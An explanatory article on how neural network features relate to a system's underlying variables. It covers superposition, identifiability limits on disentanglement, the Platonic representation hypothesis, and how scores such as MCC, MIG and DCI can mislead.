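# Whether neural networks learn a system's natural variables, and how to detect a mismatch

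## What it means for a network's features to match a system's variables

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as tomorrow's weather given today's, the next word given the words before it, or the digit in a scanned image. Measuring how well the trained network predicts a system is easier than finding out which quantities it uses to do so. Astronomers describe an orbit by position, velocity and force, but a network trained on the same orbit may predict the next position correctly using quantities that astronomers have no name for. Anyone who wants to learn physics from such a network, or to know how it will behave on an orbit unlike those in its training data, has to check whether its internal quantities match the textbook ones.

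### Layers, neurons, directions and features

A network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple function called the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each place in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is the neuron's activation. The pattern of activations that an input produces, usually at one layer, is the network's representation of that input.

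The activations of a layer with two neurons can be plotted on a plane with one axis per neuron, where each input is a point. A direction in that plane is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons' activations, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but directions are defined in the same way.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, whether or not people have a name for it. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car", while counting only what people understand would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has described but that a network predicting protein shapes might pick up. They tentatively settled on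 properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They also argued that networks mostly encode each feature as its own direction, and that the representation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

### Three senses of "natural variable"

The term "a system's variables" is also ambiguous. Suppose a program draws still pictures of a swinging pendulum. For each picture it picks an angle, a camera position and a lamp brightness, which are the factors that generate the data. Someone looking at the pictures would describe the pendulum as "almost straight down" or "in shadow". These are human concepts, which divide angle and brightness into categories wherever people find it convenient. A physicist who wants to forecast the swing needs the angle and the angular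 velocity, which are the state variables of the causal process.

A network's features can match the factors that generate its images without matching the variables that govern the system's motion. A network that compresses still images of a lamp-lit pendulum needs to encode the lamp's brightness, which affects every image but not the swing. It doesn't need to encode angular velocity, because a single still doesn't show it. The network could therefore match the generating factors perfectly and still lack one of the two variables that determine the pendulum's motion.

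Research on causal representation learning combines two of the senses. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formal model, in which each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and an unknown mixing process turns all the hidden variables together into what an observer sees. In this model, the learned variables Z₁, …, Z_D match the true variables Z\*₁, …, Z\*_D component by component if Z_j = ψ_j(Z\*_π(j)) for every j, where π is some reordering and each ψ_j is an invertible function of one number. Each learned variable then encodes one true variable and nothing else, though the order may differ and the scale may change, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A weaker standard requires only that blocks of variables correspond. For example, two learned variables may together encode a ball's position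 on a table even though neither is the east–west coordinate. The true variables are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes like these.

A network's feature may match one of the system's variables even if the person inspecting it does not recognise that variable. In a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The activation rises when the system warms up and also when two separate gases mix. Because the researcher lacks the concept of entropy, they conclude that the direction represents several unrelated things, when it represents only entropy.

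### Why correct outputs do not fix the coordinates

A network can be split at some layer into a first part that computes the representation, h = f(x), and a second part that computes the output, y = g(h). For any invertible linear map A, we can replace h with h′ = Ah and g with g′ = g∘A⁻¹, which undoes A and then applies g. The output stays the same for every input, because g′(h′) = g(A⁻¹Ah) = g(h), but every coordinate of the representation may have changed.

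Suppose a ball lies on a table at x = 3 and y = 1, and a network must output 2x + y, which is 7. One network stores x and y, (3, 1), and reads them out with weights 2 and 1. Another stores their sum and difference, (4, 2), and reads them out with weights 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 6 + 1 = 7. The two networks agree for every position of the ball, so we can't determine from their outputs which one stores x.

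Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that networks can give the same answers with very different internal representations. They worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer network without activation functions can solve a given task as well as possible. One task was to place items in a hierarchy. In one perfect solution, the internal representations of the items formed a picture of an elephant when plotted as points, and the similarities between those points no longer reflected the hierarchy. They also trained a ReLU network on images of handwritten digits and reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer on any training image.

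The algebra overstates the freedom in ordinary networks, though. Weights can absorb any linear map if nothing separates A from A⁻¹, but an activation function applied to each neuron separately restricts which maps they can absorb. For example, ReLU turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Replacing these two values with their sum and difference before applying ReLU gives (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and unmixing then gives back (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A layer with ReLU therefore cannot hide an arbitrary mixing. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the remaining freedom is reordering the neurons for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and reordering and rescaling them for ReLU.

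Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Experiments support the idea. In one from *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), a small digit-reading network of 24 neurons applied its activation function along a non-standard set of 48 directions instead of along the neurons. After training, the representations lined up with those directions and not with the neurons, whereas before training they lined up with neither. So features tend to line up with neurons because engineers usually apply the activation function along them.

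The effect is big enough to matter in a large language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of internal units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons, measured just after the activation function, as when they used the coordinates one step later, after a weighted sum had mixed the neurons together. They suspect that the activation function explains the gap. It makes features more likely to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee it.

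Regularisation, meaning any pressure during training toward simpler solutions, removes more of this freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that if a two-layer linear network also keeps its total squared weight as small as possible, the data fix all the similarities between its internal representations, leaving only rotations and reflections undetermined. Requiring the network to tolerate random noise in its weights has a similar effect, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs does not. In these networks, low error on new data gives no information about the internal coordinates, although people often take it as a sign that a network has "understood" the system.

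The path of training also matters. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, starts from random weights and takes many small steps that reduce the error, so it reaches some solutions far more readily than others. When Braun and colleagues trained their digit network from small weights, it learned a representation whose similarities followed the digit classes. They needed a separate optimisation to get the elephants. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the incentive to align features with individual neurons can be weak when features seldom occur together, and that training noise may outweigh it.

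### How a match can fail

Consider the ball on the table again, and a network that ought to encode x and y.

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | No activation in the layer changes when y changes. |
| Recoded | The layer holds the ball's distance and bearing from one corner in place of x and y. |
| Spread over neurons | x equals 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another, and both neurons also vary with y. |
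| Split | One neuron follows x on the left half of the table and a different neuron follows it on the right half. |
| Merged | One neuron rises equally with x and with y, and nothing else in the layer tells the two apart. |
| Present but unused | One neuron equals y exactly, but every weight leading out of it is zero. |

The kinds overlap, and which label fits can depend on the task. If the network has to multiply x and y, their sum and difference are the convenient quantities to store, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. For the ball at (3, 1), this gives (16 − 4)/4 = 3. Yet storing x + y and x − y also looks like spreading x over two neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses this case to show how a researcher who varies x and y one at a time would find neurons that seem to mix two concepts, although x and y are arguably the wrong concepts to test for.

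Some of these failures are very easy to create without changing a network's outputs. Braun and colleagues added neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the network contained information it didn't use. They also duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of each copy, which split a feature in two.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common in trained networks. The same Alignment Forum post mentions vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to explain the neurons of the language model GPT-2 automatically. Short explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

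A polysemantic neuron may be part of an ordinary distributed representation, in which many neurons represent each variable and each neuron helps represent several. If the layer has at least as many neurons as features and the features' directions are linearly independent, some invertible linear map gives each feature its own axis. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, using overlapping directions, so no such map exists.

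### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and three features, each either off (0) or on (1). Give the features directions spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only feature 1 is on, the representation is (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the network also recovers feature 2 or 3 correctly when it is the only one on. If features 1 and 2 are both on, the representation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are on, their directions cancel, the representation is (0,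 0), and the network recovers none of them.

Whether the triangle is the better choice depends on how often features are on at the same time. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always guess the average for feature 3, which has an expected squared error of p − p². With p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048, twelve times as much. With p = 0.5, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is only 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

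The individual neurons in the triangle are hard to interpret. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two. The second ignores feature 1 and has opposite signs for features 2 and 3. Someone inspecting the neurons one by one would find none for feature 2. Yet with p = 0.05, the network recovers feature 2 correctly whenever it is off and about nine times out of ten when it is on.

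Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this type, with a ReLU at the output, and let them learn their own arrangement. With two neurons and five features of unequal importance, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest when features were frequently active. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it represented four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with all features equally important and finds an intermediate regime, in which the represented features overlap and the network still drops some of the others. A single layer can therefore be missing some features while holding others in superposition.

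Real layers have far more than two dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so interference between any two features can stay small. Researchers disagree about how much superposition large networks contain. If they contain a lot, finding their features requires a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons, which a sparse autoencoder tries to learn.

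### Three questions for every case

Comparing a network with a system it predicts means asking whether the network contains information about a variable, in what coordinates it represents the variable, and whether it uses that information.

Whether a network contains information about a variable, which coordinates it represents that information in, and whether it uses the information are questions that need different evidence. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a variable from the activations, can show that the information is present. It can succeed even if the variable is recoded or spread out, and it will succeed perfectly on a neuron that encodes the variable but has no effect on the output because its outgoing weights are all zero. Identifying the coordinates requires comparing rival descriptions of the same information, such as x and y versus their sum and difference.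 Only changing the activations during a run and watching the output can show whether the network uses the information.

### Do networks converge on natural variables?

Some researchers expect that networks' features will match a system's natural variables in the long run. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the physical world allows compact summaries that keep the information needed for prediction at a distance, that human concepts largely correspond to those summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at the same ones. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is nearly all that affects the neighbouring gears. A learner that tracks the angle can predict well with few resources, whatever the learner is made of.

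Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network sees only images and another only text. They gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation, and training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. They also derived a form of convergence for an idealised world in which every kind of observation captures events completely. In that world, networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together end up with the same pattern of similarities, whichever kind of observation they train on.

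Huh and colleagues' main measurement uses 1,024 captioned pictures. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each picture inside a vision model and of each caption inside a language model, then counts how many they share. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score still reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. They also pointed out that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a system built for one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts.

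Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noted that wide networks look alike on some measures by chance, and that picking the best-matching pair of layers inflates the scores of deep ones. They estimated the chance score by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions. After they corrected for it, the convergence in measures of overall shape largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which items are near each other. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the remaining agreement is not only local, because models also increasingly agree on which links form the shortest tree connecting all the items. Agreement on actual distances was much weaker, both locally and globally.

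In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement between vision and language models depends on the number of items compared. Among 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so the models can agree on it without agreeing on finer details. When the set was enlarged to 15 million, the fraction of ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model shared fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model now found cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models kept agreeing as the set grew. These results suggest that images and text lead networks to similar broad categories, but the evidence that they lead to similar finer distinctions is thin.

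Most of the networks that converge learn from photographs and sentences that people made about things of human size, and shared patterns in that data could make the networks agree even if they haven't learned the natural variables. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this argument, that similarity between models does not by itself show that they represent reality, since part of it may reflect spurious correlation.

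A more basic limit of the neighbourhood test is that it cannot show whether a network's features match a system's variables, because rotating a representation changes the coordinates but preserves all distances and neighbours. Two networks could both score a perfect 1 even if one represents x with a single neuron and the other spreads it across a thousand. They could also compute different things from the same representation, because their later layers may differ. High scores would be encouraging evidence about which information networks keep, but to learn how a network encodes and uses that information, a researcher has to examine a single network's internals, preferably in a network trained on a system whose variables are already known.

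## Recovering the factors behind drawn images

Images drawn by a computer program are a convenient test of whether a network finds the right variables, because the program's author knows all of them. dSprites, one of the most widely used sets, contains small images of one white shape on a black background. The five factors that generate each image are its shape (a square, an ellipse or a heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position.

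A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to at most one factor. To test a coordinate that supposedly encodes size, a researcher holds the size fixed, changes everything else in the picture, and checks whether the coordinate's value stays the same, as it should.

### Autoencoders that are meant to separate factors

An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder uses the code to draw an approximation of the image. Training needs no labels, since the target is the original image.

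Most work on disentanglement used variational autoencoders. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training minimises the error of the redrawn image plus a penalty that grows as these curves move away from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) with independent coordinates. One variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. Others, such as FactorVAE, add a separate penalty on any statistical dependence among the coordinates. Researchers hoped that penalising the network in these ways would make it use few, independent coordinates, and so encode size in one and rotation in another. After training, they usually take only the means as the representation.

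### Why images alone do not determine the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be a shape's size and z₂ its horizontal position, each measured from its average, and suppose that both are independent standard normal variables. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

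u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. Yet u₁ has a correlation of 0.707 with size and −0.707 with position, and u₂ has a correlation of 0.707 with both.

Suppose a second drawing program picks u₁ and u₂ at random, computes z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, and draws the picture the first program would draw from z₁ and z₂. The two programs produce every image with the same probability, so an algorithm that receives only images learns the same code from either. If that code has one coordinate for size and one for position, it is disentangled with respect to the first program, but each coordinate depends on both u₁ and u₂.

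The bell curve makes this example easy, because a cloud of points from two independent standard normals is round and looks the same after any rotation. The proof extends it to any independent factors with a continuous distribution, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile.
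3. Multiply the resulting list by a matrix A that preserves lengths and has no zero entries. The values remain independent standard normals, but each now depends on every original factor. Locatello and colleagues construct infinitely many such matrices with the formula A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

For example, if two uniform factors have values 0.84 and 0.50, step 2 turns them into 1 and 0, the 45-degree rotation gives 0.71 and 0.71, and step 4 returns 0.76 and 0.76. Raising only the second factor to 0.84 changes both new coordinates, to 0.50 and 0.92.

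The previous section's reparametrisation argument concerned a layer inside one network, but this theorem concerns the data, so a better network or more images would not help. Mathematicians had known a related result since 1999. Independent sources generally cannot be recovered after an unknown nonlinear mixing, although they can be after a linear mixing if they are not normally distributed.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. It covers arbitrary ways of generating images, and real ones may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Such a method must favour some codes over others in a way that suits the data.

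### Scoring a code against known factors

When the factors are known, researchers can score how well a code recovers them. Three scores, or families of scores, come up repeatedly.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between coordinates and factors, paired one to one in the way that makes this average highest. In the rotated code, all four absolute correlations are 0.707, so either pairing gives an MCC of 0.707.

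The mutual information gap (MIG) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, the researcher finds the two coordinates with the most information about it, subtracts the second amount from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy (its total uncertainty). The MIG is the average of these results over all factors. For two jointly normal variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. Here r = ±0.707, so u₁ and u₂ each carry half a bit of information about size. The same is true for position, so both gaps are zero and the MIG is 0.

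To compute the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), a researcher trains a probe to predict each factor j from the whole code and records how much each coordinate i contributes, as a number R_ij. Disentanglement measures how concentrated a coordinate's contributions are on one factor. Dividing R_ij by the coordinate's total gives shares that sum to 1, and the coordinate's score is 1 − H/log d, where H is the entropy of the shares and d is the number of factors. The overall score is an average weighted by how much each coordinate contributes. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, to measure how concentrated its contributions are on one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe's predictions.

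A linear probe on the rotated code recovers size as 0.707u₁ + 0.707u₂, which equals z₁ exactly, and position as −0.707u₁ + 0.707u₂. For each factor, the two coordinates have weights of equal magnitude.

| Score | One coordinate per factor | Code rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 | 0.707 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 |
| Linear readout from both coordinates (R²) | 1 | 1 |

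R², the share of a factor's variance that the readout explains, is the same with or without the rotation. An MCC of 0.707 can be mistaken for partial success, though it is the lowest score any rotation of two independent factors can produce, because the better pairing always gives the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ| for a rotation by θ. With four factors, the lowest possible score is 0.5.

### Twelve thousand autoencoders

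Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoders of the time happened to have biases suited to recovering the factors. They trained more than 12,000, using six training methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. All had ten coordinates and the same architecture.

The choice of method alone explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, averaged over scores and data sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which often had enough effect for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

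Researchers can't recognise the lucky runs on a new data set, because the scores require the true factors, which nobody has. Locatello and colleagues tried to select models by quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, but found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one data set for use on another. By chance, the chosen setting would do at least as well as a random model about half the time. It did so 59.3% of the time when they kept the same score, and 54.9% when they also changed the score. On the same data set with a new seed, it did so 80.7% of the time.

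The training penalties did not work quite as intended. In most methods, a stronger penalty made the random draws less correlated across coordinates but made the means, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. Codes with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting them. This result is weak evidence against the usefulness of disentanglement itself, since few of the trained models were well disentangled.

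A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Much of the theoretical work since then has been a search for extra assumptions that make the factors identifiable.

### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

Li and colleagues sort these assumptions into several groups, and the rotated example shows how most of them work.

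**Side information.** Suppose each picture is labelled with the batch it came from. In batch A, size has a standard deviation of 2 and position has a standard deviation of 1, and in batch B the two are swapped. Size and position are still independent within each batch, but the rotated variables have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in batch A, which is a correlation of 0.6, and a correlation of −0.6 in batch B. A method that requires coordinates to be independent within every batch will therefore reject the rotation. Without the labels, it could fail to do so, since the two correlations cancel in the pooled data.

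**Time.** Suppose that in a video, size keeps 90% of its deviation from its average from one frame to the next, position keeps only 10%, and fresh noise is added to both. Each factor's next value then depends only on its own last value, plus noise. For the rotated variables, the next u₁ is 0.5u₁ + 0.4u₂ plus noise, and the next u₂ is 0.4u₁ + 0.5u₂ plus noise. Assuming that hidden variables influence each other sparsely would also favour size and position, since they need two links between frames and the rotated pair needs four. But if both factors changed at the same rate, the extra links would vanish and the video would help no more than the stills.

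**Interventions.** Suppose someone moves the shape by one unit without changing its size. This changes one coordinate in the original code but both coordinates in the rotated code, by −0.71 and 0.71. A method can rule out the rotated code if it is given such before-and-after pairs and the constraint that only one factor differs within each pair.

Other theorems instead assume a restricted decoder, such as one that draws an image as a sum of parts, each computed from its own group of coordinates.

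All of these results guarantee the right variables only if the assumption is true of the data and training finds the best solution. Li and colleagues also found, on a test set called CausalVerse, that the practical benefit of such constraints depends strongly on the training task used with them, such as redrawing whole images or filling in missing parts.

### Sparse variables

Many natural variables are zero most of the time. For example, most photographs contain no giraffe. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) worked out when this kind of sparsity lets a network recover individual variables. Their networks learn to classify, so recovery depends partly on the class labels.

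They assume that the log-odds between any two classes are a linear function of the hidden variables. A network that predicts the class probabilities perfectly must reproduce these log-odds. It computes them as a linear function of its last layer, so the part of that layer that affects the answer must be linear in the hidden variables. This requires at least as many neurons in the layer as there are independent combinations of variables that matter for the labels. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables. In experiments with eight such combinations, nonlinear encoders had lower error than linear ones when the layer had fewer than eight neurons, and both had nearly zero error with eight or more.

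Labels thus reduce the problem to an unknown linear mixing, which still permits the 45-degree rotation. Zhou and Klindt remove this ambiguity when the hidden variables are never negative and follow an exponential distribution within each class, so that small values are common and large ones are rare. They also assume that there are as many neurons as variables, that activations are never negative, that each neuron has a fixed variance within a class, and that among equally accurate networks, training is biased toward the one with the smallest average squared activation.

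Non-negativity already excludes the rotation. A picture in which only the second variable is on, (0, 1), would become (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU neuron cannot output −0.71. A mixture with only positive weights avoids negative values but increases the average squared activation. If two variables both have mean 1 and variance 1, a neuron equal to one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron equal to their sum divided by √2 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average squared activation is 3. The solution with the lowest average squared activation gives every variable its own neuron.

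The simulations were consistent with this. Networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixing in every condition, but individual neurons aligned with individual variables only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the last layer used ReLU. Even then, the alignment developed slowly. It persisted under moderate violations of several assumptions, but allowing negative hidden variables weakened it considerably.

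Zhou and Klindt also consider labels that depend on fewer combinations of the variables than there are variables. The variables can be recovered if at most k are active at once and no two different settings with at most k active variables produce the same combinations. The triangle of three features in two dimensions from the previous section meets this condition for k = 1. It fails for k = 2 if variables can be negative, because features 1 and 2 together produce the same point as feature 3 at strength −1. Recovering the variables from the compressed form takes an extra step that searches for the explanation with the fewest active variables, which is also the idea behind sparse autoencoders. When that step had to learn the directions itself, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active variable and fell as more became active, even though the theory guaranteed that the compressed form contained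 the information needed.

### Blocks of coordinates

Several identifiability theorems guarantee only the weaker, block-by-block match mentioned in the previous section. The coordinates inside a block are arbitrary, so a block for a shape's place in the image may hold horizontal and vertical position, distance and angle, or some other pair.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, asked whether that is enough for someone who wants to intervene on a concept by changing its block. They require that each concept can be computed from its own block, that setting the block to fixed values sets the concept, and that the consequences agree with a causal model of the concepts. They proved that two kinds of change to the code, alone or combined, always preserve these properties: any reversible change of coordinates within a block, and moving coordinates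 to new positions, as long as the researcher tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. Every other change breaks the properties for at least one set of concepts that someone could define on those blocks.

Their example of a harmful change uses two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂, each a block by itself. A new code stores y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they agree, and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the required value of y₁ depends on the picture. Reading x₁ also requires both coordinates. Someone who sets y₁ to 0, believing it stands for x₁, instead makes x₁ equal to x₂.

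A researcher can describe a shape's position by distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical position, and still move the shape by setting the whole block of coordinates. Changing a single coordinate has no reliable meaning, because another network trained on the same data may divide the block differently. In a small experiment with autoencoders that draw images as sums of parts, Zaghw and colleagues translated edits of whole blocks from one trained model to another, and the edits kept approximately their intended effect.

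### How the scores themselves fail

Researchers usually check theorems like these by training a network on data with known factors and reporting a score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear source separation. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. Joshi and colleagues then tested the scores on codes they built by hand, so they knew exactly how well each code separated the factors and could attribute any error to the score.

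When factors are correlated, MCC can be high even if the code mixes them. The mixed code (z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂) has an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues derive that the MCC of a mixed code approaches 1 as the correlation does. This is true of almost every mixture, but the 45-degree rotation is an exception. Its first coordinate is proportional to the difference between the factors, which becomes less related to either factor as their correlation rises, so its MCC falls from 0.71 for independent factors to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9. The DCI disentanglement score fell close to zero for codes with any substantial mixing, so it could not be used to distinguish a mixed code that contained all the information from a useless one.

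Both MCC and DCI can also mislead when a code has more coordinates than factors. If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, the two numbers together determine the angle and contain nothing else, but neither correlates perfectly with it, and MCC can use only one of them. In codes that split each factor among more coordinates, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. DCI disentanglement was misleading for codes in which every coordinate mixed several factors. It rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, although the mixing was as complete as before.

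A code with too few coordinates can still get a perfect score on some metrics. MCC averages only over the coordinate-factor pairs it has matched, so a code that keeps only one factor out of ten can score 1. Joshi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and independent factors, DCI disentanglement and completeness also approach 1 in such cases, because a factor that no coordinate predicts gets no weight in the average. Informativeness and R² do drop when factors are missing.

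However, a code can omit a factor without losing information. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A code with only temperature and current therefore contains the information in all four measurable quantities. R² and DCI detected that a factor was redundant when it depended on one other factor, but no score did so when it depended on two. Whether a network "should" have a coordinate for voltage can't be determined by a score, because it depends on the level at which someone wants to describe the circuit.

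Finally, MCC can be high even for noise. With many coordinates and few examples, some coordinate will correlate with each factor by chance. In one test with half as many coordinates as examples, random numbers reached an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this chance score of √((2 ln m)/n), for m coordinates and n examples. For a layer of 4,096 neurons and 300 examples, the bound is about 0.24. Their measured values were well above the bound. They advise distrusting MCC once there is more than one coordinate per ten examples, but this threshold is a rule of thumb, since the bound grows only with the logarithm of m. Their other recommendation is safer, which is to report the score for a random code of the same size next to the real one.

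Joshi and colleagues found no score that was reliable in all their tests. MCC, DCI and R² all worked as intended when the factors were independent, the code matched them in size, and there were enough examples. R² was the most robust to correlated factors and noise, but it can't detect the rotation that the other scores were designed to catch.

### Why disentangled coordinates need not match human concepts

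Even a perfectly disentangled code may mean little to a person. One reason, given in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023), is that generating factors can differ from human concepts. A ripe apple's appearance results from biological processes that most people know nothing about; they notice that the apple is red. A coordinate for one of those processes would match a generating factor but no everyday concept.

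The other reason applies even if the factor is familiar. Disentanglement restricts which factor a coordinate depends on, but not how the coordinate varies with it. Suppose a coordinate encodes six sizes, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. It depends only on size and has a different value for each size, so if no other coordinate carries size, the mutual information gap for that factor is 1, the maximum. But the coordinate's correlation with size is only 0.09. A person who gradually enlarged the shape and watched the coordinate jump about would have trouble recognising it as size.

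Marconato and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call alignment. Each coordinate must depend on a single human concept, and its average value must either always rise or always fall as the concept increases. They imagine a person who turns one knob per concept, watches the coordinates, and tries to name each one. For variables that need several coordinates, they allow mixing within a block if the person can still anticipate the result. Shifting and rotating the axes of a position would normally be allowed, but combining the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would not, even if the combination were reversible. They suggest testing alignment with user studies, since it is a psychological requirement that goes beyond the reversibility Zaghw and colleagues need for interventions.

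### Concept leakage

Training the coordinates on human labels doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Some classifiers are trained this way so that people can follow their reasoning. They first predict named concepts from an image, then compute their answer from those concepts alone. But a coordinate can predict its own concept accurately and still carry information about something else, which is called concept leakage.

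Marconato and colleagues describe a test with dSprites. An encoder learns to output shape and size from fully labelled images in which the shape is always in the centre. The researcher then freezes the encoder, runs it on images with shapes near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and trains a classifier to predict the corner from the encoder's shape and size outputs. If the test images combine shape, size and position independently, correct shape and size outputs contain no information about the corner. But the classifier does better than chance. Position never changed during training, so the encoder did not have to learn to ignore it, and its outputs for off-centre shapes vary with position.

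Leakage can also occur on familiar images. Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "has fur" and "has a tail", which apply to both. If the fur coordinate is 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, it correctly indicates fur for both animals but also reveals which one is shown. Some researchers attribute leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous numbers. Marconato and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is that the coordinate depends on factors other than the one it represents, and they prove that a code with no information about those other factors cannot leak.

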